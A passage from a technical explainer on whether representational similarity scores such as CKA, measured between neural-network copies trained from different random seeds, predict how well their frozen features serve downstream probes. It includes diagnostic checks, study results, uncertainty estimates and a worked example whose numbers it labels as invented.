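Some low scores do reflect lost information, as with the city models that failed to learn their task and scored near 0. A copy that diverged during training, or whose features collapsed to almost the same vector for every input, could also score low against all the others.

Copies can also keep different information, even if each trained successfully. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that models can serve one task equally well while discarding different information that the task doesn't need. This may be harmless in a finished classifier, but it may matter in a feature extractor, because the next task could depend on something that only one copy kept. Equal pre-training losses are therefore not enough reason to dismiss a low similarity score.

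The opposite mistake is to treat a low score as proof that information has been lost. Le, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *POUR*, study machine unlearning, which aims to remove the influence of chosen data from a trained model. Their work responds to evidence that linear probes could still recover supposedly forgotten classes from a model's features. When no retrained model is available for comparison, their score is higher when CKA with the original model is low on the data to be forgotten and high on the rest. On the forgotten data, a change from $(10u_1, u_2)$ to $(u_1, 10u_2)$ would count as 98% forgetting, but an unpenalised probe could still recover all the original information, so a probe is needed to check whether the class has been forgotten.

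### Finding the cause

A tester can narrow down the cause of a low cross-seed score with a few checks, starting with the cheapest:

1. **Check the rows.** Run one copy twice through the whole procedure and compare the two tables. With dropout off, the score should be 1, and a lower one points to shuffled inputs or random crops. A small number of inputs is not a likely culprit, because it raises plug-in CKA.
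2. **Look at every pair.** If one copy scores low against all the others, inspect its training loss and train a simple probe on it. If all pairs score low, a single failed run cannot be the reason.
3. **Measure the largest component.** If it holds most of the variance in a copy, look at the inputs with the most extreme values along it, and at the features with the largest variances. Then leave out those inputs, or standardise the features, and compute the score again. A large rise shows that the copies agree on much of the rest.
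4. **Predict each copy from the other.** Fit a linear regression in both directions and test it on inputs left out of the fit. In the rescaled example, both predictions are perfect. If B predicts A but A does not predict B, then B contains everything in A that the regression measures, plus something extra. Braun and colleagues found this asymmetry between networks that keep task-irrelevant information and networks that drop it. The share of variance explained is dominated by the target's large components, so the tester should also check the small ones separately.
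5. **Compare late snapshots of one run.** In the networks that Nguyen and colleagues studied, the dominant images kept changing long after the block had formed. If two late snapshots from the same run also score low but perform equally well, the low score between seeds may come from the same kind of drift.
6. **Train the intended probe on each copy.** Use the penalty and the number of labels planned for the real task. If the copies match with no penalty but differ with the planned one, the information is present in both, but its scale makes it harder to use in one of them. If a copy does worse even with no penalty and plenty of labels, it has probably lost something that a linear probe needs.

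## Does similarity across seeds predict how well the features work on new tasks?

On current evidence, similarity across seeds only weakly predicts how well the features work on new tasks. Two copies with a high CKA support similar linear readouts on average over random tasks, but one copy can still fail on the particular task a user cares about. Among networks trained from scratch with different seeds, CKA has barely correlated with differences in accuracy. Most copies of a language model perform about equally well on ordinary tasks, but copies with nearly equal training loss can differ severalfold after fine-tuning.

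### What CKA implies about linear readouts

CKA has a direct interpretation in terms of what a linear model can read from the features. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, represent a task as a column *z* of target values, one for each of *n* inputs. From centred features *X*, they choose the readout weights *w* that maximise

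$$\frac1n z^\top Xw-\frac b2\lVert w\rVert^2.$$

The first part rewards outputs that rise and fall with the target, and the second penalises large weights. The best weights are $w=X^\top z/(nb)$, so the outputs are $Xw=Kz/(nb)$, where $K=XX^\top$ is the Gram matrix. The same procedure on network B gives the outputs $Lz/(nb)$, where $L$ is network B's Gram matrix.

The dot product of the two sets of outputs measures how well the readouts agree on this task. Leaving out the constant, it is $z^\top KLz$. Harvey and colleagues then average over random tasks in which the targets of different inputs are uncorrelated and have variance 1. The average of $zz^\top$ is the identity matrix, so

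$$\mathbb E\left[z^\top KLz\right]=\mathrm{tr}(KL).$$

This is the numerator of linear CKA, and normalising it by each network's agreement with itself gives CKA exactly.

We can also convert a CKA score into a typical difference between two networks' readouts. If we scale both Gram matrices so that the readouts have an average squared length of 1, the average squared difference between the two networks' readouts is 2(1 − CKA). The root-mean-square difference is then about 45% of a readout's typical length at a CKA of 0.90, and 14% at 0.99. Without the scaling, the average squared difference is the squared centred kernel distance, and Xiong and colleagues use this result to interpret their measure.

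Changing the penalty turns CKA into other measures:

| What the penalty applies to | Resulting measure |
|---|---|
| The weights | Linear CKA |
| The outputs | Mean squared canonical correlation |
| Both, as in ridge regression | GULP, a distance based on prediction |

The readout implicit in CKA therefore differs somewhat from any probe people would train in practice. Ridge regression approaches this readout, up to scale, as its penalty becomes very large. A lightly penalised probe is closer to the readout implicit in CCA, which weights all directions equally.

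The theorem also describes only how closely two readouts agree, and they can agree because both fit the target well or because both miss it in the same way. It compares their outputs on the inputs used to fit their weights, so it doesn't describe errors on new inputs. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, a 2026 critique of similarity analysis in neuroscience, accepts the readout interpretation as established but stresses that such measures were never meant to show that two systems work the same way internally.

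### Why the average does not protect a single task

In this theorem, a random task assigns each photograph a target value unrelated to those of the other photographs. In real tasks, similar photographs usually have similar values, so the theorem averages mostly over tasks that nobody would use in practice.

The average also gives more weight to tasks with large readouts. The earlier networks, A with features $(10u_1, u_2)$ and B with features $(10u_1, u_3)$, have a CKA of 0.9999. If the target is $u_1$, both readouts return $100u_1$, up to the same constant. If the target is $u_2$, A returns $u_2$ and B returns zero for every input. The target $u_1$ contributes 10,000 to the numerator, while $u_2$ contributes nothing to it and adds only 1 to A's comparison with itself.

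Harvey and colleagues show that, for targets of length 1, the best and worst possible agreement are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of $\tfrac12(KL+LK)$, which are 10,000 and 0 here. In other cases, the worst agreement can be negative. If each network has one feature and the two features have a correlation of 0.9, CKA is 0.81. But if the target is the difference between the features, one readout rises as its feature rises and the other falls as its feature rises, so their outputs have a correlation of −0.9. Both readouts are poor, since each has a correlation of only 0.22 with the target.

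The average limits the difference on any single task, but too loosely to be useful. For targets of the same length, the squared difference between readouts on one task can be up to *n* times the average, where *n* is the number of inputs. With 10,000 inputs, that is a factor of up to 10,000.

A user who knows the family of tasks can replace the identity matrix in the theorem with $K_z$, the average of $zz^\top$ over those tasks. The agreement then becomes $\mathrm{tr}(KK_zL)$. If the only task is $u_2$, the agreement is 0 for the two networks above, which correctly reflects the failure.

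Procrustes distance is stricter than CKA in one respect. Harvey and colleagues prove that a small Procrustes distance guarantees a small average difference between readouts, but a small average difference guarantees a small Procrustes distance only when the two Gram matrices differ along few directions. For example, suppose the Gram matrices have a trace of 1, so that the squared Procrustes distance lies between 0 and 2, and the average squared readout difference is 0.02. The squared Procrustes distance is then at most 0.2 if the difference between the matrices has a participation ratio of 2, but it can reach 1 if the participation ratio is 50.

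### Rank correlations with performance

Ding and colleagues tested whether similarity is related to performance in real networks. In each collection of representations, they used the best-performing one as the reference. For every other representation, they measured how far it was from the reference and how much less accurate it was, then computed the rank correlation between the two. A correlation of 1 would mean that representations further from the reference always performed worse.

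The table gives the results for one minus linear CKA, Procrustes distance and projection-weighted CCA. The last measure could not be computed for the image networks because they had more features than inputs.

| What varied | Networks | Performance measure | CKA | Procrustes | CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training seed and layer | 10 BERT-Base models, 12 layers each | Probe: does a sentence answer a question? | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
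| Pre-training seed and layer | The same | Probe: sentiment of film reviews | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Training seed and layer | 5 ResNet-14 models, 14 layers each | Probe: CIFAR-100 | 0.51 | 0.49 | – |
| Training seed and layer | The same | Probe: house numbers | 0.37 | 0.36 | – |
| Fine-tuning seed | 100 BERT-Base models | Sentence pairs with misleading word overlap | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Pre-training and fine-tuning seeds | 100 BERT-Medium models | Sentence pairs with antonyms | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
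| Pre-training and fine-tuning seeds | The same | Sentence pairs with numbers | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Training seed | 100 ResNet-14 models | Distorted photographs | 0.04 | 0.06 | – |

The correlations of 0.88 and 0.91 are little evidence that CKA captures the differences between seeds that affect accuracy. Each collection contained 120 representations, ten copies of each of 12 layers, and probe accuracy depended strongly on the layer and only weakly on the seed. A measure can therefore correlate well with accuracy just by tracking depth. Suppose depth explains 90% of the variation in both distance and accuracy, in exactly the same pattern, and the seed explains the rest. The overall correlation would be 0.9 even if the seed's effects on distance and accuracy were unrelated.

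When only the fine-tuning seed varied, CKA correlated moderately (0.46) with accuracy on misleading sentence pairs. This is evidence that CKA can detect some useful differences between seeds, especially since Ding and colleagues computed it on ordinary sentences. But accuracy on the misleading pairs ranged from 0% to nearly 60%, and all 100 models started from the same pre-trained weights.

The correlations were much lower when the seed also affected the start of training. For BERT-Medium, Ding and colleagues combined ten pre-training seeds with ten fine-tuning seeds, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of pre-training. They also measured the accuracy of complete fine-tuned models, not of probes on frozen features. The benchmark therefore lacks the most important test for a feature extractor, which would vary only the pre-training seed and use a probe to measure the result.

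A low correlation may partly reflect small differences in accuracy between copies. If the true accuracies of several copies have a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points, two copies typically differ by about 0.6 points. If only one of any two copies is right on 10% of 1,000 test items, the choice of items adds a random error of about one point to the measured gap. Even a perfect predictor of the true gap would then have a correlation of only about 0.5 with the measured one. Ding and colleagues suggest that smaller differences in accuracy made their last tests harder. But accuracy on those tests still varied significantly between models, so noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

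Models with the same accuracy can also differ in their individual predictions, so the benchmark *ReSi* (2024) tests 24 similarity measures against differences in both accuracy and predictions. *From Layers to Networks* (2026) explains that both tests include every pair of models, instead of comparing each model with the best one, and use the final hidden layers of models that differ only in their training seed. This separates the effect of the seed from that of depth.

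*Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (Bo, Soni and colleagues, 2024) later found a closer link between CKA and behaviour. Bo and colleagues trained linear readouts on the features of 19 image models and compared the models' predictions on 20 datasets. Linear CKA had an average correlation of 0.66 with similarity in behaviour, compared with 0.70 for Procrustes and 0.22 for CCA. However, the models had different architectures, and some were untrained. CKA and behaviour both easily separate trained from untrained networks, so including both kinds could explain much of the correlation. Bo and colleagues leave differences in initialisation to future work.

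These studies test whether more similar networks perform more alike. Someone choosing a training recipe might instead want to know whether recipes with a higher average cross-seed CKA have a smaller spread in downstream accuracy. Testing that would require several recipes with several seeds each, and none of these studies has that design.

### Large differences at nearly equal loss

Yang and Park's 278 small transformers had nearly equal losses, but their accuracy on angles between cities in different regions ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Always giving the most common angle would score 0.10. Most of the runs (216) scored no more than 0.205, which is only slightly better than models whose pre-training never related the Americas to the rest of the world. Only three runs reached 0.40.

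Yang and Park matched the loss more precisely by fine-tuning 266 of the runs from the point at which each first reached the same held-out loss, but accuracy still ranged from 0.08 to 0.45. An ordinary test set, with questions that stayed within one region as the fine-tuning examples did, would not have revealed the problem. Median accuracy on such questions was 0.89, and runs that failed across regions could do as well on them as runs that succeeded.

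Fine-tuning also uses a random seed, so Yang and Park fine-tuned seven of the pre-trained models with 14 seeds each. The pre-training seed accounted for 89.9% of the variance in accuracy. However, they chose those seven models to span the range from worst to best, which increases the share due to pre-training. In a second experiment with 43 randomly chosen models and ten fine-tuning seeds each, the share was 73.6%. The standard deviation was 0.036 between pre-training seeds and 0.021 between fine-tuning seeds. The second experiment is a better guide to what a user would get from a random copy. The differences are usually a few percentage points, and the sevenfold range comes from a small number of unusually good runs.

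Lucky initial weights alone did not explain why some runs were good. Yang and Park paired the initial weights of each of ten runs with the data orders of the other nine and pre-trained all 90 combinations. A run's original accuracy predicted neither how well its initial weights would do with other data orders (correlation −0.12) nor how well its data order would do with other initial weights (0.02).

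Yang and Park mention CKA as a way to compare models but do not report it between their copies, so this experiment doesn't test whether copies with high CKA generalise alike. They did try ten other measures of each pre-trained model. Geometric summaries such as the participation ratio had correlations of at most 0.16 with later accuracy, in either direction. The pre-training loss had a stronger correlation, at −0.41. A linear readout of the new task's answers, fitted before any fine-tuning, had a correlation of only 0.32 but was better at finding the best runs. The top tenth by this measure contained seven of the 15 good runs, while the tenth with the lowest loss contained two. These measures each describe one model at a time, so we can't infer from the weak correlations of the geometric ones how well a comparison between pairs would predict accuracy.

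Even if CKA separated good runs from poor ones, it would not show which group was good. Only 15 of the 278 runs were good, so a random set of ten would include at least one good run about 43% of the time, and those sets would usually include only one. If the poor runs resembled each other, a tester who discarded the run least like the rest could discard the best one.

### Copying a representation from one run to another

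A correlation between representations and accuracy would not show that one causes the other, so Yang and Park also changed the representations directly. In one experiment, they added each city's true coordinates to the network's activations during both pre-training and fine-tuning, and accuracy across regions rose from 0.17 to 0.90. When they gave each city another city's coordinates instead, accuracy stayed at 0.17, so the benefit came from correct geometry and not just from giving each city a distinct label.

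They also transferred the representation of a good run to a poor one, in two stages:

1. They continued pre-training the poor run on ordinary data, with an extra loss term equal to the squared distance between its layer-5 activations and those of the good run.
2. They fine-tuned it on the new task with the extra term still active.

Two poor runs reached accuracies of 0.28 and 0.27. When Yang and Park instead trained the poor runs to match the good run's output probabilities, the outputs became more alike but accuracy stayed at 0.07. Both stages mattered, since the two runs finished at only 0.13 and 0.10 when Yang and Park removed the extra term before fine-tuning.

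The transfer is strong evidence that differences in representation can cause differences in generalisation. It is weaker evidence about CKA, because the extra loss term matches activations one coordinate at a time. A perfect match would give a CKA of 1, but two networks can have a high CKA without their activations matching in this way.

In another experiment, which is closer to using frozen features, Yang and Park fine-tuned all 278 runs with a penalty that slowed changes to each run's layer-5 representation. Accuracy within regions, which had been high for most runs, now ranged from 0.10 to 0.86, and its correlation with accuracy across regions rose from 0.51 to 0.67. Ordinary fine-tuning had let runs with poor representations fit the examples by reshaping their features. A linear probe cannot reshape features, so the seed may affect its accuracy even on ordinary test data.

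The same approach worked on real language models. Yang and Park fine-tuned the ten public copies of Pythia at each of two sizes, 160 million and 410 million parameters, on invented facts about which city each person lives in and which country each city belongs to. They then tested whether the models could name a person's country, which requires combining two facts. With one fine-tuning run per copy, accuracy ranged across seeds from 0.21 to 0.32 at the smaller size and from 0.30 to 0.54 at the larger.

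At the smaller size, transferring a strong copy's representation at layer 10 of 12 raised the weakest copy's score from 0.22 to 0.40. A control that kept the weak copy close to its own original representation reached only 0.26. At the larger size, transfers at layers 20 and 22 of 24 beat the corresponding control in 22 of 24 settings. One of the two source models had scored only 0.30 with ordinary fine-tuning, so a copy's fine-tuning score can understate how useful its representation is.

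The main experiments use an artificial world, and the test deliberately requires combinations that the fine-tuning examples leave out. The Pythia results show that the effect is not limited to that world, but they come from fine-tuning small language models on an invented task. Yang and Park did not test image networks.

### Smaller differences between language models

Copies of the same language model trained from different seeds usually perform about equally well on standard tasks. Van der Wal and colleagues measured the accuracy of the PolyPythias on eight multiple-choice benchmarks and found it generally consistent across seeds. They found only two outliers among the 50 runs, both with 410 million parameters. Both runs had sudden spikes in training loss, so a user could have spotted them without comparing representations. The same two runs are among the ten larger models that Yang and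 Park fine-tuned, and may account for part of the range in their results.

Copies with similar accuracy did not always give the same answers. On two of the benchmarks, van der Wal and colleagues compared each copy's answers with those of a reference copy using Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The score settled at about 0.5.

Van der Wal and colleagues also trained probes to identify grammatical and semantic properties, such as parts of speech and named entities, from a learned mixture of all layers. They measured the probes' scores, how compactly the probes could encode the labels, and how much the probes changed between snapshots of a single run. From these results they conclude that representations remain similar across seeds. The measures show that the same kinds of information become available at similar times in training, but they don't show whether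 models trained from different seeds arrange inputs in the same way.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the copies' predictions more finely. They took five seeds at each of the five PolyPythia sizes and measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the probabilities that two copies assign to the next token. It is 0 when the probabilities are identical. They found four phases:

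| Training steps | Agreement between seeds | What the models learn |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Almost constant | Outputs remain close to uniform |
| 16 to 256 | Rises sharply | How common each token is |
| 256 to 2,000 | Falls sharply | How to use the context |
| After 2,000 | Rises slowly in larger models | Better use of context |

The models' prediction error fell throughout, including in the third phase, when their predictions became less alike. Greater agreement between seeds therefore does not always mean better models. Models can agree because they have all learned the same crude rule, then disagree as each begins to learn something more useful in its own way.

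Larger models moved back towards agreement faster, while the smallest ended training about as far apart as they began. Fehlauer and colleagues also found the last two phases in the MultiBERTs, but could not check for the first two because there were no early snapshots. Yang and Park note that earlier work on the MultiBERTs also found that the pre-training seed still matters after fine-tuning.

Agreement also depended on the kind of word. Copies agreed well on common words and function words such as "the", but their predictions for rare words were further apart after training than before. This result is about predictions rather than features, but it suggests that a test on everyday text could overstate stability for specialist vocabulary.

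### Frozen image features

The small spread in probe accuracy among the eight neuron-image networks described earlier may not carry over to extractors pre-trained without labels.

The choice of probe can change which of two extractors trained without labels performs better. *Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (Lowe, Fuller and colleagues, 2026) compares MAE, which learns to fill in missing pixels, with I-JEPA, which learns to predict another network's final-layer features for the missing regions. The table gives the ImageNet accuracy of small vision transformers with frozen features.

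| Probe | MAE | I-JEPA |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 49.8% | 52.4% |
| Attentive, which learns how to combine positions | 66.4% | 61.9% |

I-JEPA's features did better than MAE's with a linear probe but worse with an attentive one. I-JEPA and MAE are different training methods, but the ranking of two networks trained with the same method from different seeds could also depend on the probe. CKA gives one score for a pair of networks, so it cannot predict which will do better when that changes with the probe.

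The training objective can also affect how risky it is to rely on a single run. When Lowe and colleagues trained networks for up to 1,200 epochs, or passes through the data, a version that predicted only final-layer features deteriorated after about 200. Its features collapsed into fewer directions, and a nearest-neighbour classifier using them became less accurate. Versions that predicted pixels or several hidden layers did not collapse. If collapse begins at different times for different seeds, networks trained for the same number of epochs could differ widely in quality. Lowe and colleagues' comparison varies the objective, so it doesn't show how often that happens.

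## What should be measured alongside the similarity score?

A CKA score doesn't show whether a probe trained on one copy would work on another, or how much a probe's accuracy depends on the copy. The measures below address both questions, and most reuse features the tester has already saved.

| Measure | What it adds to CKA | Needs labels |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out Procrustes alignment | How closely individual features match after a rotation | No |
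| Probe transfer | Whether a probe trained on one copy works on another | Yes |
| Model stitching | Whether one copy's later layers can use another copy's earlier layers | Depends on the method |
| Spread of probe accuracy | How much results on a task depend on the seed | Yes |
| Agreement of predictions | Whether equally accurate copies make the same mistakes | Yes |

### Procrustes alignment on held-out inputs

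Li and Ni's alignment of three ResNet-18 copies, mentioned earlier, used test images from CIFAR-100. The calculation for each pair of copies has four steps:

1. Standardise every feature, and split the images at random into a fitting half and an evaluation half.
2. On the fitting half, compute $Z_a^\top Z_b$ from the two feature tables and take its singular value decomposition, $USV^\top$. The best rotation or reflection is $R=UV^\top$.
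3. Apply *R* to copy *a*'s features on the evaluation half.
4. Correlate each rotated feature with the same-numbered feature of copy *b*, and average over the 512 features.

They repeated the study on CIFAR-10, leaving out the comparison of distances.

| Comparison between seeds | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Same-numbered features, before alignment | 0.003 | 0.005 |
| Same-numbered features, after alignment | 0.813 | 0.902 |
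| Distances between random pairs of images | 0.823 | – |
| Linear CKA | 0.852 | 0.924 |

The aligned CIFAR-100 value hardly depended on which copy supplied the reference coordinates (0.812 to 0.814) or on what share of the images the fit used (0.807 to 0.817 for shares from 25% to 75%).

The rotation needs to be evaluated on the half of the images not used to fit it, because a rotation of 512 features has about 131,000 free parameters. If two copies of the extractor had unrelated Gaussian features, a rotation fitted on 512 images would give an average correlation of about 0.75 on those images, and one fitted on 5,000 images would still give about 0.27. On new images, the correlation would be about 0.

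### Reliability and agreement

Li and Ni call the correlations in the first three rows reliabilities, in the statistical sense. Suppose that measuring image *i* with seed *s* gives a target value, which is the average over all possible seeds, plus noise specific to that seed. If the target values have variance τ² across images and the noise has variance σ², the reliability of a single seed is

$$\rho_1=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}.$$

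Reliability is the share of the differences between images that would reappear after retraining with a new seed, and the correlation between two seeds estimates it. A reliability of 0.813 means that about 81% of the variance in a typical aligned feature is reproducible and 19% is specific to one run.

Averaging *K* copies divides the noise variance by *K*, which gives the Spearman–Brown formula:

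$$\rho_K=\frac{K\rho_1}{1+(K-1)\rho_1}.$$

By this formula, the average of three aligned copies would have a reliability of about 0.93.

Li and Ni report CKA as agreement, because nothing calibrates it as a share of reproducible variance. A simple model shows the difference. Suppose the copies share the same principal directions, direction *i* has variance $\lambda_i$ and reliability $\rho_i$, and the noise is independent between copies. With many inputs,

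$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_i\lambda_i^2\rho_i^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}.$$

If every direction has a reliability of 0.9, CKA is 0.81. A CKA of 0.852 would correspond to a reliability of 0.92 in every direction. The measured reliability of 0.813 is lower, as we would expect if the large components that dominate CKA are more reproducible than the average feature.

The distinction matters when someone uses the number in a calculation. Noise weakens the correlation between two measurements, and the textbook correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the measurements' reliabilities. If the observed correlation is 0.60 and both reliabilities are 0.9, the corrected value is 0.67. Using 0.81 for both reliabilities would give 0.74.

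Even genuine reliabilities can mislead if they come from too few seeds. Li and Ni used two seeds when they applied the textbook correction to the correlation between two scores of how hard training images are. In 70 of 100 classes, the corrected correlation had an absolute value above 1, which is impossible. Some of the estimated reliabilities were close to zero. They recommend correcting only when both reliabilities are clearly above zero.

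Their embedding results come from three small supervised networks, so 0.813 is not a benchmark for large extractors pre-trained without labels.

### Moving a probe from one copy to another

Alignment also lets researchers test whether a tool built for one copy works on another. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, tested this on nine copies of Pythia-70m using a sparse autoencoder, a small network that reconstructs activations by combining a few features from a learned dictionary. Without alignment, one copy's autoencoder reconstructed the later layers of the other copies less accurately than always predicting the average activation. With one rotation for each pair of copies at each layer, it recovered 85% to 99% of the variance.

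The individual dictionary features matched less well. Even after alignment, the correlation between a feature's activity in two copies of the model averaged 0.25 to 0.44, depending on the layer. Like CKA, the share of variance recovered depends mostly on the directions with the most variance.

A tester can run the same kind of test with a linear probe:

1. Use unlabelled inputs to fit the rotation that maps copy B's centred features onto copy A's.
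2. Train a probe on copy A's centred features.
3. Apply the unchanged probe to copy B's rotated features on new inputs.
4. Compare its accuracy with that of a probe trained directly on copy B.

If a linear probe trained on copy A and one trained on copy B both do well on B, the two copies hold the task's information in matching directions. If only the probe trained on B does well, B has the information but arranges it differently. If neither does, B either lacks the information or holds it in a form that a linear probe can't read.

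Linear regression can correct the differences in scale described earlier, which a rotation cannot, so trying both shows whether a failed transfer is due only to those differences.

### Model stitching

Model stitching is a similar test applied inside the network. Csiszárik and colleagues took a frozen network's activations at some layer, passed them through a linear map, and fed the result into the remaining layers of a second frozen network. If the combined network is about as accurate as the second one, the second network's later layers can use the first network's representation.

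Direct matching fits the map between two networks to their activations by least squares, while task-loss matching trains it to make the combined network perform well. With task-loss matching, Csiszárik and colleagues joined ResNet-20 classifiers from different seeds at most layers with almost no loss of accuracy. The worst case, after the first convolution, kept 80% of the original accuracy. Direct matching did worse and failed at several layers. In later layers, a rotation worked as well as an unrestricted least-squares map.

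High accuracy after task-loss matching is weak evidence of similarity. In *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, Balogh and Jelasity (2024) trained ten ResNet-18s and ten small vision transformers on CIFAR-10 from different initial weights. They checked how often each similarity measure rated a layer as most similar to itself and how often it picked out the corresponding layer in another network of the same architecture.

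| Measure | Itself, ResNet | Itself, transformer | Other copy, ResNet | Other copy, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-loss matching | 63.8% | 24.2% | 35.3% | 10.0% |
| Direct matching, accuracy after stitching | 100% | 100% | 66.4% | 11.9% |
| Direct matching, error of the fit | 100% | 100% | 92.5% | 25.2% |
| Procrustes distance | 100% | 100% | 19.2% | 18.3% |
| Linear CKA | 100% | 100% | 96.1% | 34.8% |

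Task-loss matching often rated a different layer as more similar to a given layer than that layer was to itself. Balogh and Jelasity argue that a map trained this way produces activations unlike any the second network normally receives, but that these still lead the network to the right answers. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) reports that stitching can also succeed between networks that rely on different visual cues, and calls high similarity in such cases misleading.

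Task-loss matching is meaningless at the final layer, where it uses only the second network's output layer. If that layer has weights *W*, a map *M* gives the outputs *WMh* plus a constant. When the rows of *W* are linearly independent, training can turn *WM* into any matrix of the right size, so the procedure amounts to training a linear probe on the first copy, and the result contains no information about the second. Direct matching avoids this problem. Replacing the output layer with a probe turns direct matching into the transfer test above, which is more useful for a final-layer feature extractor.

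### The spread of probe results

None of these tests replaces training the intended probe on every copy. The spread of the results depends on what the tester measures, as Sellam and colleagues found when they trained small networks on frozen features from the MultiBERTs to work out whom a pronoun refers to. Accuracy was steady across the 25 copies, at 62.6% with a variation of 1.2 points. They also measured gender bias, as the correlation between the networks' choices for 60 occupations and the actual gender balance of those jobs. That correlation ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 depending on the pre-training seed, a difference between the copies that accuracy alone would not have shown.

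Training the readout also adds randomness, so Sellam and colleagues trained five readouts per copy. The average bias per copy had a standard deviation of 0.11 across copies. Averages over random sets of five runs, drawn regardless of copy, had a standard deviation of only 0.05, so most of the spread came from pre-training.

Small differences in accuracy are a poor reason to prefer one seed's model over another's. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) cites an earlier finding that seeds with better results on one test set did no better on average on another (correlation 0.031). It also cites a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points in ImageNet accuracy over 50 seeds. In its own experiments, certified robustness, which is provable resistance to small changes in the input, had a standard deviation of 28.8 points over ten seeds.

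The agreement between two copies' predictions needs a reference value. For fine-tuned MultiBERTs, Sellam and colleagues used pairs that shared a pre-training seed and differed only in the fine-tuning seed. These pairs agreed on 93.6% of examples in a standard sentence-pair task, while pairs that also differed in pre-training seed agreed on 90.1%. On sentences designed to defeat a common shortcut, the figures were 88.3% and 81.9%. For frozen features, the equivalent reference is the agreement between two probes trained on the same copy with different labelled samples.

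### Uncertainty over seeds

Because the 45 pairwise scores from ten seeds overlap, a standard error that treats them as independent will usually be too small. One remedy is to leave out one seed at a time, together with all its pairs, and recompute the mean score $m_{(i)}$. With *S* seeds and $\bar m$ as the average of these means, the standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{S-1}{S}\sum_{i=1}^{S}\left(m_{(i)}-\bar m\right)^2}.$$

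Another option is to resample whole seeds with replacement. Some samples then contain the same copy more than once, and the tester has to drop the pairs that compare a copy with itself, since their CKA is always 1.

*Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations* (2026) deals with the same problem when comparing language models with brain activity. It trains ten copies per objective and correlates each copy's map of brain similarity with the average map of the other nine. It also splits the ten copies into two groups of five, correlates the groups' average maps, and applies the Spearman–Brown formula to estimate the reliability of the ten-copy average.

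Error from the choice of inputs is separate from variation across seeds and can be much larger. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) compared image networks with human brain scans, using five seeds per training method. In a high-level visual area, the standard deviation over seeds was at most 0.002. But the interval for the difference between untrained and conventionally trained networks, allowing for the choice of images, ran from −0.014 to 0.004. Reporting only the variation across seeds would therefore have greatly understated the uncertainty.

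For probe accuracy, the Multi-Bootstrap of Sellam and colleagues accounts for both kinds of error by resampling copies and test examples together. When they used it to compare two ways of reducing gender bias in BERT, the *p*-value was 0.132, compared with 0.005 when they resampled only the copies and 0.053 when they resampled only the examples. Their proof applies to averages of per-copy scores such as accuracy, but not to averages over pairs of copies, so the leave-one-out calculation suits CKA better.

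### A worked example with five seeds

All numbers in this example are invented. A conservation group wants to use a vision transformer, pre-trained without labels, on photographs from wildlife cameras. The group has five copies of the model that differ only in random seed.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Inputs | 10,000 wildlife photographs, the same for every copy, without random crops |
| Layer and pooling | Final layer, 768 features, averaged over all patches |
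| Estimator | Debiased linear CKA |
| Mean over ten pairs | 0.938 |
| Standard error over seeds | 0.009 |
| Standard deviation over 20 separate subsets of 10,000 | 0.002 |
| Baseline: shuffled pairs | 0.00 |
| Baseline: two untrained copies | 0.41 |
| Baseline: final layer and the layer three below, same copy | 0.80 |
| Feature reliability after held-out alignment | 0.84 |

The pairwise CKA values are:

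| | Copy 2 | Copy 3 | Copy 4 | Copy 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy 1 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Copy 2 | | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Copy 3 | | | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Copy 4 | | | | 0.92 |

The group also trains linear probes for three tasks. In the collar task, half the animals wear a tracking collar, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

| Probe accuracy (%) | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 | Copy 4 | Copy 5 | Standard deviation |
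|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species | 91.2 | 91.0 | 91.4 | 90.9 | 91.1 | 0.2 |
| Habitat | 84.0 | 84.5 | 83.8 | 84.3 | 83.9 | 0.3 |
| Tracking collar | 83 | 81 | 64 | 82 | 80 | 7.9 |

The mean CKA is high and well above every baseline. With five seeds, a 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors on either side of the mean, from about 0.91 to 0.96. Treating the ten pairs as independent would have given a standard error of 0.004, less than half the correct size. The choice of photographs matters much less here than the choice of seeds.

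Copy 5 has the lowest CKA with the others, but its probes work normally. Using CKA to screen out the odd copy would have discarded copy 5 and kept copy 3, which has typical CKA scores but fails on collars.

The failure is too large to be noise. With 800 test photographs, each collar accuracy has a standard error of about 1.4 points, and retraining copy 3's probe on new labelled samples changes the result by only about a point. For species and habitat, with 5,000 test photographs each, the differences are small enough that the choice of test photographs could explain them.

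CKA does not detect the problem because collars account for so little of the variance. Suppose the direction that separates them accounts for 0.3% of the variance and the participation ratio is 30. Losing that direction lowers CKA by only 0.0003, according to the earlier formula for a scrambled component.

Probe transfer narrows down the cause. After alignment, copy 1's collar probe scores 77% on copy 2 and 54% on copy 3. A probe with a hidden layer, trained on copy 3, reaches 79%. Copy 3 therefore still encodes collars, but not in a form a linear probe can decode. The group can use any of the five copies for species and habitat. For collars, it should test the copy it plans to use, or switch to the probe with a hidden layer. The group can't tell how common such failures are, because one failure in five is compatible with a true rate from 0.5% to 72%.

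### With only one or two seeds

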